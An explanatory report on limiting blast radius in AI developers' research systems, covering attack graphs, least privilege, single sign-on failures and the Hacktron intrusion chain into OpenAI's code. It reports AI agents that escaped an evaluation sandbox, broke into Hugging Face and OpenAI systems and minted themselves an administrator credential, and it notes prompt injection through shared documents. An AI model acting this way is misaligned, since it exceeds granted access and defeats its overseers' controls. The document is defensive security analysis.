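# Access segmentation and blast-radius limits in AI developers' research infrastructure

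## What an AI developer's research systems hold and who can reach them

Access segmentation divides an organisation's computer systems into zones, so that access to one zone does not give a person or program access to the others. It limits the blast radius of a break-in, which is everything an intruder can read, change or control after compromising one account, credential or machine. Nearly every large organisation has to limit this damage, but the problem is harder to solve for companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time). Their most valuable property is either a file that anyone can run after copying it or an idea short enough to pass on in conversation, and the people who produce both use many different systems every day.

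### The systems and what they hold

Developers arrange their systems differently and publish little about them, but a research environment generally has these parts:

- Office tools: email, chat, calendars and shared documents. Research plans and results pass through them all day.
- A code repository, often a monorepo, meaning one repository that holds most or all of the company's projects. The training code sits here, and usually the configuration of the computing systems too.
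- Experiment clusters, which are large groups of machines with AI chips. A scheduler assigns jobs to machines. The jobs read training data and write logs, results and checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training run saves along the way.
- Evaluation sandboxes, closed-off environments in which staff test what a model can do, including things they would not want it to do anywhere else.
- Weight storage. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it.
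- Connecting services: the sign-in system, the store of passwords and keys that programs use (usually called "secrets"), the service that delivers software packages, and the build and monitoring tools.

The connecting services link to every other part, so an intruder who controls one of them may be able to enter several zones at once.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they contain the results of all the computing, data and technique that went into a model, and because they are comparatively practical to guard, since a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file. Weights still need protection in five settings: training, research such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the company's own internal use, the public service that customers call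 over the internet, and the premises of outside organisations that run the model themselves. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably reduce this.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and findings that make a developer's training more effective, are much harder to restrict access to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), locates them on developers' hard drives and in documentation, chat channels and people's heads. Some are tiny, and experts at the researchers' workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

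The two kinds of loss also differ in what the thief gains. Someone who steals weights immediately has one working model. Stolen methods can't be run and are of little use without chips, data and engineers, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. As a measure of what such methods are worth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for methods than for weights. That makes sense, because few people need to read the weight file but a great many need to read the code.

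### One researcher's day

A researcher wants to test whether a change in training makes a model better at mathematics. The researcher logs in on a laptop with a password and a hardware key. That login gives access to email, chat and the team's documents, which include a colleague's recent results. The researcher edits the training code with an AI coding assistant that can read the same repository, then submits a job to the cluster. The job reads a dataset, starts from a stored checkpoint and writes a new one, while the researcher follows its progress on a dashboard. The new checkpoint then goes into an evaluation sandbox for testing.

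On a quiet day, the researcher types a password once and uses ten systems: email, chat, documents, repository, assistant, scheduler, dataset store, checkpoint store, dashboard and sandbox.

Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person reach many separate systems with one login. It depends on an identity provider, a system that checks who someone is and then issues a token, a digital credential that other systems accept as proof of identity or permission. A repository, for example, receives only the token, never the password, and relies on the identity provider to have checked the person correctly. Programs carry credentials too. A job on a cluster runs under a machine account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person, and may keep using that account long after the researcher who started the job has gone home.

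If someone else gets hold of the laptop or the token, they can reach the same ten systems as the researcher. They can then search the documents for passwords and the code for keys, and may find one that opens a system the researcher couldn't reach. Security staff use the term "lateral movement" for an intruder's progress from the first compromised system to others.

SSO is still a useful security measure, and RAND lists it among the measures for its lowest security level. It lets a company require a hardware key from everyone and cut off a departing employee in one step, whereas with ten separate passwords the company could forget to revoke any one of them. But SSO also makes the company depend heavily on one login, and what an intruder can do with that login depends on how much access it gives.

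Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic rule for that in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, each person or program has only the access that its present task needs. They had accidents in mind as much as attacks, since narrow permissions limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. Under this rule, the imaginary researcher's job could read one dataset and one checkpoint, but not the whole store. The rule is hard to apply in research because the next experiment may need a different dataset, and often nobody knows which one until the current results are in.

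Zero trust, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set it out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020, Special Publication 800-207), is a design that checks every request and grants nothing merely because the request comes from inside the network. Many companies used to let anyone inside the office network move around it freely. Zero trust comes in degrees, so outsiders learn very little from a company's announcement that it "has zero trust". RAND asks for some of it at each of its first four levels, using a maturity scale from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that runs from "Traditional" to "Optimal".

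Segmentation is still necessary alongside both, because permissions drift and checks fail. A boundary between zones keeps a failure in one zone from giving access to the others.

### Theft, tampering and loss of service

Most of the attention goes to theft, in which an intruder copies weights, methods or data. The victim may never notice, because the originals stay in place.

Tampering means changing code, data, weights or records without authorisation. Without stealing anything, someone who can edit training data can damage a model, and someone who can edit test results can make an unsafe model look safe. In Operation Aurora, a precedent from outside AI, intruders compromised trade secrets at Google and other US companies. They could also have altered source code, according to a 2010 *Wired* article cited by RAND.

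Loss of service means work stops because an intruder has deleted data, locked machines or disabled something everything else depends on. According to RAND, NotPetya, a destructive program that hit many organisations, caused more than $10 billion in damage.

Defences against one of these harms can do nothing about another, or even make it worse. Making a dataset read-only prevents tampering but not theft. Backups protect against deletion, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. RAND limited its report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded the integrity and availability of models, so a good grade on its security scale is weak evidence that nobody can corrupt an experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on developers, lists tampering with sensitive data alongside theft.

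### Who might get in

Criminals mostly want money, and will take billing records or credentials as readily as research. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have a login. Some act from grievance and others under pressure. RAND catalogued 38 routes to model weights, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. States can combine hacking with human spies and legal powers, and can spend years on an operation.

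RAND sorted attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system should be able to stop. The resource figures are rough upper limits, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse them for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Intruder it should stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
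| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money and skill but much more access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
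| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure |

The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, though a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for blast radius, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

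The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

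ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. OpenAI replied that it uses several layers of protection, and Anthropic said that defence against advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence for the grade, but Anthropic had itself acknowledged gaps in its defences against sophisticated insiders and states in a risk report that August, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. If the grade is right, it is doubtful whether the companies could stop even organised criminals or their own staff, though the news coverage focused on Chinese hackers.

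AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with access to real systems, don't fit the table well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an evaluation sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox allowed only one connection, to an internal service for installing software packages, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets. RAND's definition of an insider assumes a lot of access and modest skill, but these agents started inside the company with the skill of a professional hacking team.

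### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counted one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and pointed to a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers. Developers have also lost methods. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

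The finding about weights needs some qualification after October 2026, when intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The second breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a day later the intruders used the provider to reach those machines and run their own job. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the compromised information. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, adds that the intruders in the first breach in some cases reached partially created models.

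The damage spread beyond Fireworks. According to Inc. Russia, the coding tool Cursor traced an attack on its product to an access key it had given Fireworks. Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal data. A Fireworks customer was exposed to a break-in at a cloud provider it may never have dealt with.

It is therefore no longer safe to say that intruders have never reached an AI company's stored weights. However, Fireworks is a hosting company, and no public report up to early December 2026 confirms the theft of a frontier developer's own weights. In October, OpenAI accused people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of extracting hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with its models. OpenAI said they did not compromise a database, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model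 Reasoning*. Internal zones offer little protection against this kind of copying because it goes through the service that the company sells.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modest reassurance about state attacks, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

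## Mapping what one compromised account can reach

Because there are few public cases to learn from, a developer has to use its own records to map what controls what and work out how far an intruder would get. Security researchers call this map an attack graph.

### Drawing the map

The map starts with a list of people, machine accounts, groups, tokens, machines and the assets worth protecting, such as the weight store and the code repository. Machine accounts are the hardest part, because there are so many of them and nobody remembers what most are for. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted ten for every human user on the main cloud platforms and found more than 80% of them inactive. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) advises companies to record what created each machine account, what it connects to and what it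 can access. Outside suppliers with a login belong on the list too, since the second Fireworks breach began at a supplier.

Next come the arrows. An arrow runs from A to B if whoever controls A can also control B. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, needed only four kinds:

- from an account to each group it belongs to
- from an account to each machine it administers
- from a group to each machine its members administer
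- from a machine to each account that logs in on it

The arrow from a machine to an account is easy to forget because nobody granted it as a permission. When someone logs in, the machine usually keeps a token that lets it act for them without asking for the password again, and whoever controls the machine can use that token. Sign-in systems normally work this way, so the intruder doesn't need a software flaw. For weights and other data, the final arrow should also show whether it allows reading or changing them, because a thief only needs to read them.

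Suppose a developer has 400 researchers, all in one group. The group has administrator rights on a shared test machine because people kept needing to install things on it. Last week a cluster operator logged in to that machine to fix a fault. The operator administers the job scheduler, which can read stored weights. The arrows now run from any researcher's laptop to the researcher's account, then to the group, the test machine, the operator's account, the scheduler and the weights. Each permission on this path had a sensible reason, yet a list of who may read the weights wouldn't include any researchers.

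To find such chains, a program starts at one account, follows every arrow out of it, then follows every arrow out of whatever it has just reached, and stops when it finds nothing new. The account's blast radius is everything the program has reached. Following the arrows backwards from the weight store finds every account and machine from which an intruder could reach it. Both searches are fast, even with millions of arrows, because the program looks at each arrow only once. Listing every route would be impractical. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) illustrates this with cities joined by roads. If ten cities all connect to each other, 3,628,800 routes visit all ten.

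The last step is to find the few arrows whose removal cuts the most paths. In the example, taking 400 researchers out of the group would work, but so would barring the operator from logging in to the test machine, a single change that disrupts almost nobody. When there is a single target, finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is a textbook problem called minimum cut, which computers solve quickly. The problem gets much harder when there is no single target, or when removing some arrows is more disruptive than removing others in ways nobody has written down.

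### Heat-ray and the snowball

Dunagan and colleagues studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They coined the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion in which the attacker takes over one machine, uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process with the accounts found on those. They didn't want to protect only a few important machines, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be a disaster.

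The Heat-ray system therefore looks for a sparse cut, which is a small set of arrows whose removal splits the map into two large parts. Finding the exact best cut is intractable at this scale, so Heat-ray samples starting points, finds the shortest paths from them and counts how many cross each arrow. An arrow that many paths cross is a good one to remove, unless somebody needs it for their job. To learn which arrows people need, Heat-ray shows an administrator 900 suggestions at a time and records which ones the administrator accepts or rejects. It uses the answers to estimate how much disruption removing each of the other arrows would cause, then computes a new cut.

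The test data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows. Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random and counted how many of them would let an intruder reach more than 1,000 others. They also tried rules of thumb for choosing what to remove.

| Changes made to the map | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still reach more than 1,000 others |
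|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Each powerful account may log in to only one machine | over 776 |
| Large groups lose administrator rights on many machines | over 503 |
| Both rules together | over 240 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

Ten rounds reduced the number of dangerous starting points by 96%. Reviewing the 9,000 suggestions took less than three hours, and 1,745 were accepted. The first round stands out most because it contained only 78 changes. Dunagan and colleagues credit most of its effect to just nine of them, which removed administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. From the third round on, most changes kept powerful accounts from logging in to ordinary machines.

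The 96% comes from recomputing the map, so it measures how much the known paths shrank and does not directly measure break-ins prevented. It also comes from one organisation nearly twenty years ago. But both methods started from the same map, so the comparison with the rules of thumb is good evidence that looking at whole paths works better than looking at one account or group at a time.

An AI developer needs different versions of this analysis for weights and research methods. Weights are stored in a few known places and few people need to read them, so a minimum cut suits them. Research methods are spread across laptops, documents and chat, so Heat-ray's measure of how much of the organisation an intruder can reach from an ordinary machine fits them better. That measure will also be harder to improve, because people use more of the access paths in their daily work.

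### BloodHound and later research

BloodHound, released in 2016, made this kind of map common. It originally covered Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in most large companies. Andy Robbins, one of its creators, explained the principle with an example in which Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator on Mary's. Bob is then in effect an administrator on Mary's computer too, perhaps without anybody having intended it.

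SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, contrasts the attack graph with the "access graph" that auditors use, which records who has permission to use what. An access graph can look fine even when two individually harmless permissions combine into a dangerous path. SpecterOps has found companies in which every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used those rights.

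The paths persist even where companies know about them. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes attack-graph analysis as standard industry practice. But it cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to the top tier, the accounts and systems that control everything else. SpecterOps reports that its customers often cut their top-tier exposure by more than 30% in the first 30 days, and that one had closed every such path after six months. These are a vendor's figures about its own product and have no comparison group, but they fit the pattern in Heat-ray's first rounds.

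Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found something similar in cloud systems, where a small fraction of the resources lay on a large share of the attack paths, the routes an intruder could use to reach something valuable. The average organisation had 351 of these paths, but 42% had none that Microsoft could find and 7% had more than 1,000.

When staff sign in through one product, keep code in another and run jobs in a third, a company needs a map that covers all three. In March 2026, SpecterOps extended the commercial version of BloodHound to the identity provider Okta, the code host GitHub and Mac computers (Kohler, *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft*, 2026). It added Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's identities for AI agents in July (Help Net Security, *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security*, 2026). These additions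 matter for AI research because the researcher described in the previous section crosses most of the boundaries between such systems in a day.

Academic work since Heat-ray has mostly looked for better sets of arrows to block. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) shows how to compute the best set. The problem is intractable in general, but real Active Directory maps have a structure that makes it manageable. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) extends the approach to larger maps and notes that blocking an arrow takes work, since someone may have to audit it before revoking the access or adding monitoring.

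Ngo criticises much of this research for treating the map as fixed and for recommending removals that a company can't carry out. One remedy in the thesis is an assistant that shows an administrator one risky path at a time, asks what can be removed, and uses the answer to choose the next question. Another is to place decoys on paths that have to stay open, so that an intruder who uses a decoy sets off an alarm.

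Attackers use BloodHound too. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data they needed amounted to instructions for breaking into it. An AI developer's map would show the shortest route to its weights, so the developer should restrict access to the map about as tightly as access to the weights.

### Permissions that nobody uses

The easiest permissions to remove are those that nobody needs, and there seem to be many. Microsoft found that in 2023 the 209 million identities on its customers' clouds used only 2% of the 51,000 permissions they held. Half of the 51,000 were high-risk.

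Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions. That figure understates use among people who work in a system, because in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything. Active workers used 17%, which is probably the better guide to research systems that people open every day. Oso sells permission software, and its sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access.

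University researchers Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analysed 789 open-source applications made of small cloud programs that run when triggered. They compared the permissions developers had granted each application with those it needed, which they worked out from its code. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

A minority of very careless cases pulls that average up, since 52.3% of the applications had no excess permissions. Much of the excess in the others came from wildcards, which grant every action on a service, or on all services, in one line. Programs that shared one set of permissions across an application held about 96 times what they needed, compared with 3.6 times where each program had its own set. In one task-management application, five programs shared six permissions and each needed only one, so an intruder who took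 over the program that lists tasks could also have deleted them.

None of these studies covers an AI developer's research systems, and I know of no reason in them to expect research to be tidier.

Some unused permissions are also still necessary. Someone may need to restore a backup only once in three years, and 90 days of records will miss that permission. For powerful accounts that must keep rarely used rights, Dunagan and colleagues suggest limiting where the account may log in, which removes the arrows leading to it without changing its permissions.

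### From the map to a yearly chance

The number of accounts found by the backward search from the weight store allows a rough estimate of risk. Suppose each of a developer's 1,000 accounts has a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. If *n* of them can reach the weights, the chance that an intruder compromises at least one of those *n* is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. If there is also an identity provider that opens everything and has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that an intruder can reach the weights is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995ⁿ.

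| Accounts that reach the weights | Accounts alone | With the identity provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

The percentages for a single account and for the shared identity provider are invented, but the pattern is useful. Going from 1,000 accounts to 10 removes most of the risk, and at 1,000 the provider makes no visible difference. With 2 accounts, the provider makes up about half of the remaining risk, and removing those two still leaves 1%. As other access shrinks, the provider makes up more of the remaining risk, until the developer gains more from protecting it, or from keeping the weights out of its reach, than from removing more accounts.

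How soon this happens depends on the two percentages. The provider contributes more risk than the accounts roughly when its chance of compromise exceeds the sum of theirs, which here means when there are fewer than two accounts. If the provider's chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, even a single account would be the bigger risk to the weights. A compromised provider would still be worse in another way, because it would also let an attacker reach everything else.

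The value of *n* has to come from the map, because the official list can be incomplete. At the imaginary developer above, that list might hold one operator and one machine account, while the true figure is over 400.

### Where the map misleads

Some errors make the map overstate what an intruder can reach. It treats every arrow as certain to work, although a firewall or an alert analyst might stop the intruder. Heat-ray also ignores when each login happened, because it assumes people will log in to the same machines again. To test how much this mattered, Dunagan and colleagues assumed instead that no login recurred and that tokens disappeared immediately. An intruder starting from the median machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

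Missing arrows are more dangerous, because they make a system look safe. Arrows can be missing because they depend on software vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that the median cloud workload had 4 known high or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November, a rise it links to AI models that are good at finding them. Many of those flaws were presumably already in the software in February, so a map drawn then would have left them out. A map based on permissions alone would probably also have shown no way out of the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped in July.

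AI agents add access paths that no permission system records. If an agent reads a shared document and can run code, anyone who can edit the document may be able to steer the agent by planting instructions in the text. Van Tuyl warns that companies tend to check whether such a system's output looks safe and pay less attention to what the system can do.

Permissions also change every day, sometimes without any action by the company that relies on them. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, Amazon accidentally added the right to read stored files to a ready-made set of permissions for its support staff, who were meant to see only descriptions of the data. Logins change even faster. A map therefore needs constant updating, and even a current map needs testing against the real systems. Yet only 39% of the more than 500 security and identity leaders surveyed for SpecterOps' *Trends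 in Identity Attack Path Management* (2026) said they evaluate attack paths continuously.

A weakness of the calculation is that it assumes compromises are independent. Datadog found that 60% of organisations run software components released less than 24 hours earlier. If an attacker hijacks one of those components, every machine that installs it may be compromised on the same day. In the calculation, a shared component is much like the identity provider, because a single failure can expose many accounts.

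If ten accounts were always compromised together rather than independently, the yearly chance of losing at least one would drop from 4.9% to 0.5%, but the intruder would then hold all ten. This correlation matters most for safeguards that assume two accounts won't be compromised together, such as a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. If compromises are independent, the chance that both approvers' accounts are compromised in the same year is 1 in 40,000. If one bad software update can compromise both, the chance may be as high as 1 in 200.

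## How single sign-on turns one failure into many

Every system behind a shared login relies on the identity provider, so how far a failure spreads depends on where in the login process it happens and what each system checks before it lets someone in.

### A login, step by step

Suppose a researcher opens the code repository in the morning.

1. The repository finds no current login in the researcher's browser, so it sends the browser to the identity provider with a request that names the repository.
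2. The identity provider checks the researcher's password and hardware key. If the researcher has already logged in that day, it usually skips this step.
3. The identity provider writes a token. It contains a few statements, called claims: who the user is, who issued the token (the issuer), which system may accept it (the audience), what it permits (the scope) and when it expires. The provider then signs the token.
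4. The browser carries the token to the repository.
5. The repository checks the signature and the claims.
6. If everything is in order, the repository starts a session. It stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser, and the browser sends this back with every click so that the researcher doesn't have to log in again.

In many systems, the browser carries only a one-time code, which the repository exchanges for the token. There may also be separate tokens for identity and permissions.

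The identity provider signs tokens with a private key that only it should hold, and it publishes the matching public key. Any system can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key issued a token and that nobody has altered it since. Okta's *Stealing OAuth Tokens With Open Redirects* (2021) explains that in SAML, a common standard for SSO, the signed message is the proof of who the user is, so its integrity is critical.

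A valid signature shows only where the token came from. The repository also has to check the claims.

| Claim | What the repository must confirm | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's own identity provider issued the token | Someone who controls another provider can log in as an employee |
| Audience | The token is for this repository | Someone who controls another system can reuse the tokens that arrive there |
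| Scope | The token permits this action | A token meant only to confirm a name can open files |
| Expiry | The token is still valid | A token stolen last year still works |

The audience check matters because every system the researcher logs in to receives a token for that researcher. If ten systems accept one another's tokens, an intruder who controls the least secure of them can use the tokens that arrive there to enter the other nine.

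Even together, these checks don't establish who is presenting the token to the repository. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them.

### How each part can fail

An intruder who steals the single sign-on system's private signing key can issue a valid token for any user. Changing passwords or using hardware keys doesn't help, because the intruder never goes through the login page. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of US officials, including the commerce secretary.

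Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but its business email system also accepted tokens signed with it because that system didn't check the issuer properly. The key was also overdue for retirement. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021 after the process led to a large outage, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that investigated. When the board reported in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

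Signing keys also turn up where nobody meant to leave them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a model under test inside OpenAI gave itself a new administrator credential, using signing-key material that agents had left there earlier.

**A system can accept a real token for a use it wasn't issued for**, even when the identity provider's key is safe. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for businesses, keeps each customer in a separate section called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that one of Entra ID's older interfaces failed to check which tenant certain internal tokens came from. An attacker could have used a token from their own tenant to act as any user, including top administrators, in almost any other company's tenant.

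Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-55241) within days of Mollema's report and said it found no sign of abuse. Customers could do little to check this themselves, because reading data through the old interface left no record in their own logs.

A system can also accept a valid token and match it to the wrong person's account. Many services identify returning users by the email address in the token. Truffle Security's *Millions at Risk Due to Google’s OAuth Flaw* points out that whoever buys a failed start-up's internet domain can recreate the old staff's email addresses and log in to services the company used. Truffle Security found more than 100,000 such domains for sale. It estimated that they could give access to over 10 million accounts, assuming ten employees per company and ten services per employee.

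**A hijacked session.** An intruder who copies the cookie from a researcher's browser can continue the researcher's session without a password or hardware key. A stolen repository cookie gives access to the repository, but a stolen identity provider cookie can give access to all ten systems, because the provider will issue new tokens to whoever presents it. Some companies let several services share one cookie. Okta warned in 2021 that under this arrangement, an intruder who compromises one subdomain (a part of a website with its own address) may be able to compromise the whole SSO system.

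Two years later, in autumn 2023, an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, which sells identity services to thousands of companies. Okta's support staff had asked customers for recordings of browser traffic to diagnose faults, and some of the recordings contained live session tokens, which the intruder used to take over customers' sessions. The intruder got in through a machine account. Okta thought its password had most likely leaked from an employee's personal Google account, where the employee had saved it while using a work laptop.

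Short expiry times limit how long a stolen session is useful, but intruders are getting faster. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) relays a case from Microsoft in which an attacker's AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes, well within the lifetime of a one-hour token.

Employees lose phones and hardware keys, so the help desk has to be able to restore their access. A caller who convinces the help desk that they are the employee gets a working login without stealing a token. In August 2023, Okta warned that callers had persuaded help desks at several US companies to reset the extra login checks on top administrators' accounts. The following month, MGM Resorts, a casino company, had a break-in that press reports traced to a call to its help desk. MGM estimated the cost at about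 $100 million.

In the attacks that Okta described, the callers wanted administrators' accounts because an administrator of the identity provider can reset other people's logins, add users to new groups and connect new applications. Some intruders connected a second identity provider that they controlled and used it to log in as other employees. The checks on issuer, audience, scope and expiry do not prevent this, because the administrator decides which issuers count as valid.

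An attack graph links each help-desk worker who can reset an administrator's login to everything that administrator controls. A company that counts only its administrators will underestimate how many people could access everything.

If the identity provider stops working, nobody can log in, even if there has been no break-in. On 28 August 2025, many users couldn't log in to OpenAI's services for about an hour, and some who were already logged in couldn't renew their session tokens. OpenAI's *Incident Summary* (2025) traces the failure to one slow database cluster behind the authentication systems. Engineers restored service partly by making tokens last longer, a sensible emergency measure that also gives anyone with a stolen token more time to use it.

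This outage affected customers, but a similar failure in a research environment could lock staff out of the repository, the cluster and the dashboards at the same time. A long training job might also stop because it couldn't renew its token. The cause may lie outside the company. On 18 November 2025, WorkOS, which sells sign-in services to software companies, had login errors because of a fault at one of its suppliers, according to its *AuthKit authentication challenge issues* (2025).

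SSO can reduce the time that at least one system is inaccessible, but it makes all of them more likely to be inaccessible at once. Suppose any login system is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. With ten independent logins, a researcher would find at least one system inaccessible about 1% of the time, but would almost never find all ten inaccessible. With one shared login, all ten would be inaccessible together 0.1% of the time.

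### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code in under 72 hours. They describe how in *Hacking OpenAI*, published under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026).

The forum ran on software and servers belonging to another company, Discourse. Visitors could log in to it with their OpenAI accounts, so it received a sign-in token for each person who did. The researchers suspected that control of the forum might lead further into OpenAI through this login. They turned out to be right, because each of these things trusted the one before it:

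- Whoever controlled the forum's server could get at the sign-in tokens of people who had logged in there.
- Because of what Hacktron calls an SSO misconfiguration on OpenAI's side, this was enough to take over the same people's accounts in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- Some of those people were OpenAI employees, and at least one had connected Codex to the company's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code.
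- Through that connection, Codex could read OpenAI's internal monorepo and propose changes to it.

According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, the intruders only needed the employees to have logged in to the forum. The employees didn't have to click on anything or make a mistake that day. The intruders never needed anyone's password, and a hardware key would not have helped, because the employees had already passed that check themselves.

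In their attack graph, Dunagan and colleagues drew an arrow from each machine to every account that logs in on it. Here the machine was a web forum run by a supplier, so a graph that covered only OpenAI's own servers would have left out this arrow.

The researchers began examining the forum on 23 July and gained control of it between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July. They sent OpenAI a report between 08:00 and 10:00. Between 13:30 and 15:30 they entered employee accounts and used one employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it takes effect. Getting from control of the forum to the monorepo took at most ten and a half hours, including the time spent writing the report. They then stopped testing. At 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side.

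The harmless pull request would have added Hacktron's name and a link to a documentation file, and nobody at OpenAI accepted it. The researchers wanted to prove that they had access without learning anything sensitive. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. The two accounts are compatible, since proposing a change to a repository involves reading a little of it. Both parties have an interest in describing the access as limited, but neither disputes that it was real.

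An intruder with other intentions could have taken much more. People who know OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though they don't think it holds model weights. The hijacked accounts also contained private conversations with ChatGPT. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that some employees had connected internal email to their accounts. The section on machine accounts and AI agents discusses how much such connections should allow.

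OpenAI told CBS News that it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. That remedy suggests the tokens allowed far more than a help forum needs, which is only to confirm who someone is. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays Hacktron's view that the forum was only an example and that any other service using the same OpenAI login would have given the same result. If so, repairing only the forum would have left those other services exposed.

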